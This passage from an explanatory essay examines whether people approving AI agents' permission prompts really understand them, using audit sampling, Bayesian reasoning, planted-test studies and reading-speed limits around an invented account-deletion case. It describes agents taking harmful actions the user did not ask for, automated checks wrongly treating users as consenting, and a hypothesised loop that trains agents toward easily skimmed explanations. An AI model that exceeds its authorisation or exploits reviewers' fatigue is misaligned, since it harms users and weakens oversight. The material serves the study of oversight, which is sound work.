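Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. The person answering has often performed the control and has a reason to describe it favourably. Even an honest person may describe their usual practice instead of what they did in a particular case, and if, like Stephan, they kept no records, nobody can check the answer. Inquiry is much better at revealing that a control has failed. If the manager admits to never opening the lists, the auditor needs little other evidence. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective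 than that it is effective.

Observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and people may behave differently when watched. With an auditor beside the desk, the manager would probably read all 180 words of the prompt.

Inspection is the test that most resembles checking an approval log. The PCAOB's example of inspection as a test of a control is looking through records for evidence of authorisation. This works well for finding out whether someone authorised a deletion, but much less well when the control is supposed to be a review.

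Auditors sometimes also need evidence of what people intend, for example when the accounts depend on whether management plans to sell a building. The FRC acknowledges that there may be little evidence to support what managers say about their intentions, and suggests considering whether they have carried out their stated intentions in the past, what reasons they give, and whether they are able to do what they say. An auditor could use similar signs to judge whether the manager who approved the deletion understood it, such as sensible questions about earlier deletions, the reasons given for approving this one, and access to the account data. These signs are indirect, but they are harder to produce afterwards than a confident answer.

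### Review controls and the sign-off

Suppose a finance manager receives a monthly report on travel costs, compares it with what they expected, asks about any large difference, and signs the report. Auditors call this a management review control. The signature, called a sign-off, is the manager's statement that they did the review.

In October 2013, PCAOB staff published an alert about problems that its inspectors often found in audits of controls, including review controls. The Center for Audit Quality, a membership organisation for US audit firms, summarised the alert in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*. According to the summary, checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. A finance manager's signature looks the same whether they spent an hour asking questions about a report or never opened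 it.

Auditors look at what the reviewer did. The invented examples below apply the main items in the summary to the travel report and the deletion.

| What the auditor examines | Travel report | Account deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The manager expects the sales team to have spent about £40,000 | The manager expects about 300 accounts to have become inactive since the last clean-up |
| Threshold for investigating | Any team more than 10% over | Any list more than 20% longer than expected, or any paid subscription on it |
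| Follow-up of differences | The manager asks why sales spent £52,000 and checks the invoices | The manager asks why there are 1,200 accounts and why 40 have subscriptions |
| Conclusion | An airline charged twice, and the company gets a refund | The filter catches customers who never log in, so the manager refuses the request |
| Competence and authority | The manager knows the budget and can reject expenses | The manager knows how customers connect and can refuse a deletion |

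An expectation is useful only if it is detailed enough. A company-wide total can hide one team's overspending if another team spends less than usual. Likewise, the manager could accept a total of 1,200 accounts as plausible but would probably question a line that read "paid subscriptions: 40".

The reviewer also depends on the data in the report. The CAQ summary advises auditors to test both the review and the controls over the system-generated report it uses. In the deletion case, this could reveal that the "last login" column misses some active customers, an error the manager could not find even by reading the list carefully.

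Auditors also cannot assume that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. Under the US standard, they have to test the control directly. If no customer complained in March, the managers may have reviewed every deletion well, or the agent may have proposed only sensible ones.

Audit firms have had problems with their own sign-offs too. Before a firm issues its report, a separate reviewer evaluates the audit team's most important judgements. In December 2013, the PCAOB reported that firms' written methods for these reviews generally met its standard, but that in a number of audits with deficiencies, the reviewer should have noticed the problem. The standard also requires enough documentation for an experienced auditor unconnected to the audit to understand what the reviewer did. Few approval notes would meet that requirement. It would rule out "Reviewed, OK" but probably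 allow "Asked why 40 accounts have subscriptions, refused until the filter is fixed".

### New rules on electronic evidence

PCAOB added paragraph .10A to AS 1105 to cover electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as purchase orders. It takes effect for audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows an auditor to skip the separate test after concluding that there is at most a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable.

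In a financial audit, paragraph .10A would probably apply to the approval log if an outside vendor runs the agent and the company downloads the log for its auditor. The auditor could compare the download with the vendor's copy. Paragraph .10 already requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces itself, or the controls over them, and to evaluate whether the information is detailed enough. A log that cut off the list of 1,200 accounts partway could be accurate but not detailed enough to show what the manager approved.

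The IAASB is revising ISA 500. In August 2026 it published drafts of this and two related standards, with comments due by 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors, who now have only to consider the relevance and reliability of information, would have to evaluate both. The draft lists five attributes of reliability (accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility), and auditors would decide which matter for a particular test.

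A hash chain mainly helps establish that an approval log is authentic. Checking that the log is complete requires a second source, such as the database's own list of deletions. Bias matters most in the agent's summary, because the agent wrote it while asking for permission.

Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. By that definition, a company that stores every approval but never tests any has no audit evidence about its approvals, though an auditor could obtain some from the stored records.

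The accompanying draft of ISA 330 would let auditors respond to some lower-risk items with tests of controls alone. If the IAASB adopts this change, auditors will sometimes rely more on reviews by a company's managers, and they will do more damage if they mistake a signature for a review. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final standards, and the board proposes that they take effect at least 18 months after approval.

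### Testing one month of approvals

Suppose the company's agents carried out 300 deletions in the month when the manager approved removing the 1,200 accounts. If the company had told its managers to review deletions as the table describes, and to write down the expected number of accounts before opening each list, an auditor could test whether they did.

The auditor would start by checking the review's design, following one deletion from the agent's proposal to the change in the database and asking the people involved what the procedure requires of them. The PCAOB calls this a walkthrough. If the managers cannot see which accounts have subscriptions, the review cannot catch the mistake in the deletion case, so there is little point in testing how faithfully they perform it.

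Next, the auditor decides what would count as a failure. The FRC's standard tells auditors to identify the conditions that indicate someone performed the control and those that indicate a departure from it. For the deletions, an approval could fail if any of these is true:

- The approver had no authority to refuse or could not open the account data.
- The approver did not record an expected number before opening the list.
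- The list crossed a threshold, but there is no record of a question and an answer before the approval.
- A second reviewer with the same information would have refused the request.

Auditors should set these conditions before looking at the approvals. Otherwise, an auditor who likes the manager may decide that a missing question was unnecessary.

The auditor should draw the sample from the database's own list of deletions, so the sample can include deletions that bypassed the approval step. It also helps if managers don't know which month the auditor will choose. The PCAOB wants auditors to vary the timing and types of their tests from year to year to make them less predictable.

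### How many approvals to sample

Let p be the share of the month's approvals that would fail the test. If the auditor picks one approval at random, it passes with probability 1 − p. If the auditor picks n approvals independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To have probability c of finding at least one failure, the auditor needs a sample large enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − c

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − c). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

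n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

The auditor rounds the result up to a whole number. If a quarter of the approvals would fail and the auditor wants a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, the formula gives −4.605 / −0.2877, or 16.01. The auditor therefore needs to check 17 approvals, because 16 would give only a 98.998% chance.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, arrive at the same number. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and have the people responsible explain them aloud. If those people cannot, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work. All nine sample sizes in their table match the formula:

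| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues assume that auditors choose approvals at random and that failures are independent of each other. Drawing from the whole month meets these assumptions well enough, but taking 17 approvals from one morning would not, because a manager in a hurry may have rushed all of them. The formula also assumes an unlimited number of approvals. If a month has only 300 approvals and 75 of them would fail, a sample of 16 without repeats is just enough.

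Another assumption is that the auditor recognises every failure in the sample. If the auditor recognised only half of them, a failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the auditor would need to sample 35 approvals instead of 17.

A clean sample of 17 is good evidence against a failure rate of 25% or more, but weak evidence against lower rates. If 5% of approvals would fail, about 42% of samples this size would contain no failures. The sample also has only about a 6% chance of including the deletion of the 1,200 accounts, since it covers 17 of 300 approvals.

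An auditor worried about large mistakes should therefore also examine specific deletions, such as every one that removed more than 500 accounts. The PCAOB allows this but does not treat it as sampling, and auditors may not project the results to the rest of the month. If half of the largest deletions fail, the company still doesn't know how many of the small ones would, so it needs the random sample to estimate how the reviews usually go.

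### A second reviewer and the approver's questions

For each approval in the sample, a second reviewer would repeat the decision. This person should know as much about the customers as the first manager did, but not what the first manager decided or whether anyone complained. They also need the data as it was before the deletion. Without a backup, the accounts they need to inspect no longer exist.

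If the second reviewer finds the 40 paying customers and refuses the request, the auditor has strong evidence that the first manager missed a mistake that a competent review could have caught. If the second reviewer also approves it, the fault may lie in the design of the approval process rather than with the first manager. Perhaps the screen doesn't show subscriptions, or nobody outside the engineering team knows how some customers connect.

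When most requests deserve approval, high agreement between the two reviewers is weak evidence that the manager read them. Suppose 290 of the 300 requests deserved approval. A manager who approved everything without reading would agree with a perfect second reviewer on 96.7% of them. About 55% of random samples of 17 would contain no bad requests, and in those samples this manager's decisions would look identical to a careful manager's. A company can make reperformance more revealing by mixing in harmless requests that look dangerous.

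The auditor should look for evidence that the approver questioned or checked the request, such as messages to colleagues, replies to the agent, or a record of the approver opening the account list. A request sent back with a correction is especially good evidence, since someone who approves everything would not have sent it back. The auditor should also check that any questions came before the approval, because a question sent later, such as after customers complained, could not have changed the decision.

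The lack of questions from an approver is evidence of a failed review only if there was something to ask about. If the manager expected 300 accounts and the list held 290, none with a subscription, approval without questions would be reasonable. But a list of 1,200 accounts was four times as long as expected, and 40 of those accounts had subscriptions. If the manager approved it after 9 seconds and there is no record of a question, the approval fails the test.

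The auditor could still be wrong about whether a review took place, since the manager may have discussed the filter with a colleague beforehand and left no record. Auditors accept this risk because the company can easily prevent it by asking managers to write a sentence about what they checked. A company with this rule can fairly count an undocumented review as a procedural failure, but not as proof that the manager never thought about the deletion.

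### Effective reviews and individual understanding

Financial auditors want to know whether a control prevents or catches errors large enough to matter in the accounts. An approver can help a control do this without understanding the action. If the company had told its managers to refuse any list that included a subscription, the manager could have stopped this deletion by following the rule, without knowing why paying customers had no logins. The auditor would be right to call that review effective, but the manager might still have approved a different harmful deletion that the rule did not cover.

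A control can also fail when the approver understands the action, for instance if a superior insists on a deletion. Testing would reveal the failure, but the cause would be the approver's lack of real authority to refuse, which more training on how to read prompts would not fix.

An audit result for a month of approvals also may not hold for a single one. The PCAOB does not require a control to work every time to be effective, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. The company's deletion reviews could therefore pass the audit even if the control failed for the removal of the 1,200 accounts. That may be acceptable for financial accounts, where small errors barely affect the total, but it does not help the 40 customers affected by this removal.

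Still, the result for the month is useful when someone disputes one approval. If the auditor found good questions in nearly every sampled review by this manager, the manager is more likely to have thought about the disputed deletion too. If the auditor found none, the manager's claim to have considered it carefully would need much stronger support. Evidence from the disputed approval itself should count for more than the manager's usual habits, since careful people sometimes rush.

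Even in the audits that Bodkin and colleagues designed to test understanding, a research team passes if at least one member can adequately answer each question about the important parts of the work. That is sensible for a large project, but the deletion had only one approver. A colleague who understood the filter could have helped only by speaking to the manager before the manager approved the deletion.

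## What approval rates and planted tests reveal

An auditor can calculate the approval rate from the log with much less work than it takes to reconstruct each decision in a month of approvals. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts or that the agent rarely proposes anything bad, because nearly everyone approves a sound request, whether they understand it or not.

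### What one decision is worth as evidence

Suppose an examiner thinks there is an even chance that the manager understood a request, and then learns that the manager approved it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the approval should change the examiner's mind. With U for "understood" and A for "approved":

P(U | A) = P(A | U) × P(U) / [P(A | U) × P(U) + P(A | not U) × P(not U)]

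The examiner needs to know how often people who understand such a request approve it, and how often everyone else does. The rates used here are only illustrative. If the request is sound, people who understand it might approve it 98% of the time, because they occasionally stop to ask something, and the others might approve it 99% of the time. Then:

P(U | A) = (0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.497

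The approval lowers the examiner's estimate of the probability that the manager understood from 50% to 49.7%, which very slightly weakens the company's case.

Refusing a harmful request is much more informative than approving a sound one. Suppose 90% of people who understand the harmful request refuse it, and 5% of the others refuse it out of general caution or by accident. A refusal then raises the examiner's estimate that the approver understood from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. An approval of the same request lowers the estimate to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates, which is 18 to 1 for refusing the harmful request and almost exactly 1 to 1 for approving the sound one.

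The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues behaved roughly like this. With the most helpful display, they understood much more than with the conventional prompt, but approved slightly fewer sound requests (103 out of 120, compared with 110). They also refused many more harmful requests (91 out of 120, compared with 54). If we know only that a volunteer approved a sound request, there is a 48% chance that they had used the helpful display rather than the conventional prompt. If we know only that they refused a harmful request, the chance is 63%. This is well below 95% because the displays did not neatly separate people who understood from those who didn't.

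### What an approval rate can hide

Thousands of approvals are not much better evidence of a manager's understanding than one. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. At the illustrative rates, a manager who understood everything would approve 97.9% of requests, and one who understood nothing would approve 99.0%. Almost all of that difference comes from how they treat sound requests, and a small change in the agent's work could easily shift the approval rate by as much.

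Anthropic compares the 97% with how users respond to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, 39% of which they reject, and concludes that many people click through permission prompts by reflex. The comparison does show that users are willing to say no to the agent. But a careful user could have both rates, because people can reject a plan when they would prefer to do the work another way, and a routine command leaves much less to disagree about.

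An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The two figures don't show whether users became less careful, the agent improved, or the mix of prompts changed. They also leave out prompts that people have switched off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

A company needs to know how its managers respond to harmful requests, but it can't responsibly wait for real ones. It can run a planted test by inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous among the real requests. This also directly checks for what Lumbroso calls a rubber stamp, because the company changes the content of a request and sees whether the answer changes.

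### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest published test of this kind on people approving an agent's commands is the trial behind Anthropic's switch to automated checks in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it would not run anything dangerous.

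Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers stopped and how many only the check stopped. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

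A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the check flagged it would have caught 943 of them, only six more than the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, but fatigue probably explains at least part of the drop.

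The 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how people behave at work. The testers' own projects were not at stake, and a developer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read before approving. Some testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do any harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in an article that argued for using it.

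Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, accepts the main result, because asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never likely to be safe. But Willison points out that the check missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the check defeats instructions planted by attackers.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real projects. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data. People who keep manual approval may also do different work, which could explain part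 of the gap.

The automated check makes mistakes about consent too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic concedes in its earlier post that the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

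### From a catch rate to the share who understood

The share of planted requests that people refuse, called the catch rate, is not the same as the share of people who understood them. Some people understand a dangerous command and approve it anyway, and others refuse it without understanding it. Let u be the share who understand, d the refusal rate among those people, and g the refusal rate among everyone else. The catch rate c is then:

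c = u·d + (1 − u)·g

If people who understand refuse more often than the others, this gives:

u = (c − g) / (d − g)

Anthropic measured c, which was 0.136, but not d or g. The result depends heavily on what one assumes about them.

| Assumption | d | g | Share who understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who understands refuses, and nobody else does | 1 | 0 | 13.6% |
| Half of those who understand refuse, and nobody else does | 0.5 | 0 | 27.2% |
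| Everyone who understands refuses, and so do 5% of the others | 1 | 0.05 | About 9% |

The second row might describe testers who saw that the command was dangerous but thought it couldn't hurt anything in a test environment. The 5% in the third row is a guess, but it is close to the roughly 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse. If testers who didn't understand the command refused it 3% of the time, u would be about 11% with d at 1.

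The equation sets no useful upper limit on the share of testers who understood the command. All of them could have understood it if only 13.6% of those who understood refused it. That is hard to believe, but the catch rate alone can't rule it out. Adding testers wouldn't narrow the range much, because with 1,053 of them the margin of error on c is already only about two percentage points. Asking the people who approved what they expected the command to do would narrow it far more.

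A good planted test makes d as high as possible by using a request that almost anyone who understood it would refuse. A request that merely goes beyond the agent's task may not meet that standard. In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day, and seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Thirty people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't include a call. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The prompts described both actions in plain language, so people probably understood both and objected much more to the public post.

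A company also has to estimate g, which requires knowing how often the same people refuse sound requests. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the players who caught every threat had blocked every command, and a manager could get a perfect catch rate the same way without reading the requests.

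Even a selective refusal may show only that someone recognises an alarming command. Players of the game missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of those that opened files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords and keys. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of players approved. It runs a script that sent data to an outside server, and the script's contents appeared in the history just above the prompt. In the deletion case, a manager who refused a planted request to "delete all accounts" could still fail to notice that the login filter catches paying customers.

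### Why people miss rare dangers

Catch rates vary widely between these tests.

| Test | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About a third | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most helpful display | Half | 75.8% |

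People did worst where harmful requests were rarest, but the tests also differ in their tasks, participants and prompts. For instance, players in the game knew they were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers did not.

Experiments on visual search isolate the effect of rarity by changing only how often a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes how making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the images contained one as when half did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

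Rarity mostly changes how much evidence people want before they say a target is present, and has much less effect on their ability to tell a target from other objects. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers also look at fewer objects and answer "no threat" faster when targets are rare.

Approvers could similarly miss rare bad requests, although reading an approval prompt is not the same as searching an image. A manager who would recognise a bad deletion in a training exercise might miss one at work after hundreds of sound ones. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, rarity had more effect when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Approvers get a rough version of this feedback when they approve many requests and nothing goes wrong.

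A company that fills a training session with harmful requests will probably overestimate the share its managers would catch in an ordinary week. Planted tests are more realistic if they are rare and arrive during normal work.

### How approving wears people down

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage goes further, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

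The argument starts with the approver, who is trying to finish their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Most prompts are routine, so approvers learn to answer quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch back to careful thinking when an unusual request arrives. Over time, they also lose practice at the work they have handed over, and with it some of the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to step in as machines do more of the work.

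Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If a tired person approves an action because the agent's explanation sounds confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour explanations that are easy to skim, which make later approvals even less careful.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' self-reports, and the loop is still a hypothesis. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the claim about attention, but it is not evidence about skills lost over months.

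Fewer prompts would not necessarily solve the problem, because they did not make people strict in Yan's study. Another group in that study first wrote standing rules for the agent, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. This group approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among people who had to approve everything. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people in the first group saw a prompt for such an action only if their own rule required the agent to ask.

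Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for fatigue by tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often over time. On its own, that measure has the same weakness as the approval rate, because disagreement also falls when the agent improves. Planted tests, which the paper calls canaries, avoid this problem because the company knows the right answer to each one. If a manager catches fewer tests in December than in June, and the tests are equally difficult, improvements in the agent can't explain the drop. The company could respond by giving the manager a break, a different task or more training.

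### Threat images in airport screening

Airports already run planted tests on a large scale. Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that, without these tests, most X-ray screeners would get almost no feedback on their work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the system reveals that it was fictional.

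The system records the share of inserted threats that each screener detects. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum share to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta and colleagues reported a detection rate of 88% at the airport they studied, and earlier studies found averages of about 80% and 90%.

Testing alone probably wouldn't make approvers perform as well as airport screeners. Screeners are trained and certified to look for particular kinds of objects, and the planted images mean they see threats more often. An approver often has to decide whether an ordinary-looking action is wrong in its context, usually while doing another job. Airport screening does show that an organisation can run planted tests during real work and act on the results.

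### Tests that people learn to recognise

If approvers learn to spot the tests, their catch rate will be poor evidence of how they treat real requests. Airports have this problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with inserted threats. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share of unrealistic images was 65% when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

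An approver could recognize a planted request if it has nothing to do with the agent's task or names a customer who doesn't exist. A safer method is to start with a genuine request and change one important fact. The company could take last month's deletion request, which was sound, and change "24 months" to "24 days", so the manager would have to read the filter to notice the problem.

Realistic tests can still teach people to look only for what the tests contain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen and added trials that always contained a target. The added trials helped students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. But when students were looking for both a T and an O, and only one of them appeared in the added trials, they got no better at finding the other.

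A company whose planted tests all contain a bad filter may therefore train its managers to check filters without making them any more likely to notice a wrong recipient. It should vary the tests, and claim only that its managers catch the kinds of mistake it has included. The training helps protect customers, but it also means the test results overstate how well managers would catch mistakes without tests.

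*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. For companies that mainly want to stop more mistakes, a second approver may therefore be a better use of the time, although adding one won't by itself show how carefully the first approver reads.

### Workload, deception and surveillance

Planted tests add little work. The median decision in the study by Hossain and colleagues took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the display. At 39 seconds each, two tests a month would take a manager about 16 minutes a year. A refusal could take more time if the manager then stops the agent or warns colleagues about an attack that never happened. The system should therefore reveal the test as soon as the manager answers, as airport systems do.

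The company also has to keep planted tests separate from real requests. A planted test shows the manager an action that the agent did not propose, which is roughly what the attackers did to Bybit's executives. The system must run nothing if the manager approves, and the log must label the request as a test. Without that label, an auditor could later find an approved deletion of active accounts and have no way to tell that it was a test.

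Deceiving staff is harder to justify if they don't know that tests exist. A company can announce that it uses planted tests without saying when or what kind. This may make managers more careful, but it treats them more fairly, and the extra care doesn't harm customers.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge individual performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Managers who earn a bonus for catching planted tests could simply refuse more of everything, which would raise g and improve the catch rate even if they understood no more than before. It would be better to publish results for the whole team, next to its refusal rate for sound requests, and to respond to poor results first by checking the workload and the approval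 screen.

### What a test says about one past approval

Planted tests, like an audit of a month's approvals, show how people usually decide, but they can't establish what the manager understood when approving the deletion of the 1,200 accounts. If the tests are rare, it also takes a long time to collect enough results to assess one person. A manager who refuses eight out of ten planted requests could have a true refusal rate between about 44% and 97%.

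But an examiner has to start from some probability that the manager understood, and planted tests are a better basis for it than a guess of 50%. With the illustrative rates for harmful requests (d = 0.9 and g = 0.05), a manager who refuses 80% of planted tests understands about 88% of them. If the real deletion was about as hard to judge as the tests, the examiner can start from 88%. The manager approved the deletion, though, and at those rates only 10% of people who understood it would have approved it, compared with 95% of people who didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the manager understood falls to about 44%.

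For a manager who refused only 13.6% of the planted tests, the figure would start at about 10% and end at about 1%. To learn more about this one decision, the examiner needs evidence from when it was made, such as how long the prompt was open.

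## What reading time, clicks and gaze show

The manager's 9 seconds come from the disputed approval itself, so they are more direct evidence about it than a planted test or a monthly audit. Nine seconds also looks short for reading a 180-word prompt, but how strongly that counts against the manager depends on how the software measured the time and how fast people can read.

### Measuring dwell time

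A dwell time can be wrong if its start and end come from different clocks. Suppose the manager's laptop records when the prompt appeared, a server records the decision, and the laptop's clock is 40 seconds slow. The log then shows 49 seconds instead of 9, which is long enough for an average reader to finish the prompt. If the laptop's clock is 40 seconds fast, the log shows minus 31 seconds, which is obviously wrong. Mixing up time zones usually adds or removes whole hours, so an auditor should notice that too. Developers can avoid these errors by timing both events on one device with a monotonic clock, a counter that only runs forwards and is unaffected by corrections to the date and time.

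Even an exact time may include minutes when nobody was reading. Software can stop the timer when another window covers the prompt, or when nobody has touched the mouse or keyboard for a while. But people often sit still while they read, so a strict limit on inactivity would also exclude time spent reading.

Over longer periods, elapsed time can increase while reviewers put in less effort. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, yet they approved more of the code and commented on it less. Yu and colleagues think the code probably spent longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time examining it.

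Batch approvals make it hard to tell how long a person spent on any one action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a person decides on several related actions at once, or approves a whole plan before the agent starts. As with Cigna's batches of claims, an average time per action would not show which actions the person examined.

A timer on the prompt also leaves out any reading the approver did elsewhere, for instance in an email from the agent that morning or, as in one version of the deletion case, with a colleague the day before.

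### The reading-speed limit

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300, and people who are reading in a second language are slower. The number of words someone can read in a given time is:

words = words per minute × seconds / 60

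For the manager, that is 238 × 9 / 60, or about 36 words.

| Speed | Words a minute | Words in 9 seconds | Time for 180 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 26 | 62 seconds |
| Average | 238 | 36 | 45 seconds |
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 45 | 36 seconds |
| Scanning for a particular word (an older estimate) | 650 | 98 | 17 seconds |
| Severe loss of understanding above this speed | 1,000 | 150 | 11 seconds |

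To read the whole prompt in 9 seconds, the manager would have had to read 1,200 words a minute. According to a 2016 review of speed reading that Brysbaert cites, nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning. The eyes limit reading speed because they take in about seven or eight letters at each pause and pause four or five times a second. At the lower end of both ranges, 9 seconds is enough for 252 letters and spaces, or about 42 words. That estimate is high, because the 9 seconds also include deciding and moving the pointer to the button.

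The dwell time is therefore strong evidence that the manager did not read the whole prompt while it was on the screen, just as 1.2 seconds per claim would be too short to read a patient's file. It does not show which part the manager read. Suppose the prompt has nine sentences of 20 words each, and the last one mentions the 40 paying customers. At the average reading speed, a manager who started at the top would have got no further than the second sentence, but one who skipped to the end could have read the warning in 5 seconds and approved anyway.

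A long dwell time is much weaker evidence. If the log showed 45 seconds, the manager might have read every word once, read the first sentence five times, or looked out of the window.

If a company sets a minimum time of 45 seconds for this prompt and queries every faster approval, it will query about half of the people who read all of the text. With a minimum of 11 seconds, it would wrongly accuse almost nobody of skipping text, but would miss many people who skimmed. The company should also set a separate minimum for each kind of prompt, because the median decision time in the study by Hossain and colleagues more than doubled between the fastest and slowest of the four displays.

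### Approvers who need only one line

Nine seconds can be enough if the approver already knows most of the prompt. Suppose the manager sees the same 180-word form every month, and only the filter and the number of accounts change. The line "Delete every account with no login for 24 months" takes about 2 seconds to read, which leaves about 7 to think about it.

Experts in other fields also ignore much of what is in front of them, sometimes for good reason. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked professional fingerprint analysts and novices to compare prints, one of which contained a hidden image of a gorilla. When the gorilla was large, the analysts were more likely than the novices to miss it. Robson and Tangen think this probably reflects expertise, because the analysts were filtering out something largely irrelevant to the comparison.

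An expert who takes a shortcut will catch a mistake only if it is in the part they read. A manager who always checks just the filter and the total would miss a new sentence about subscriptions at the end. The company can test the manager's explanation if it stores which lines changed since the previous request. If only the total had changed, 9 seconds was probably enough to read everything new. If the sentence about paying customers was also new, the approval would be harder for the manager to explain.

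### Reading times for online terms

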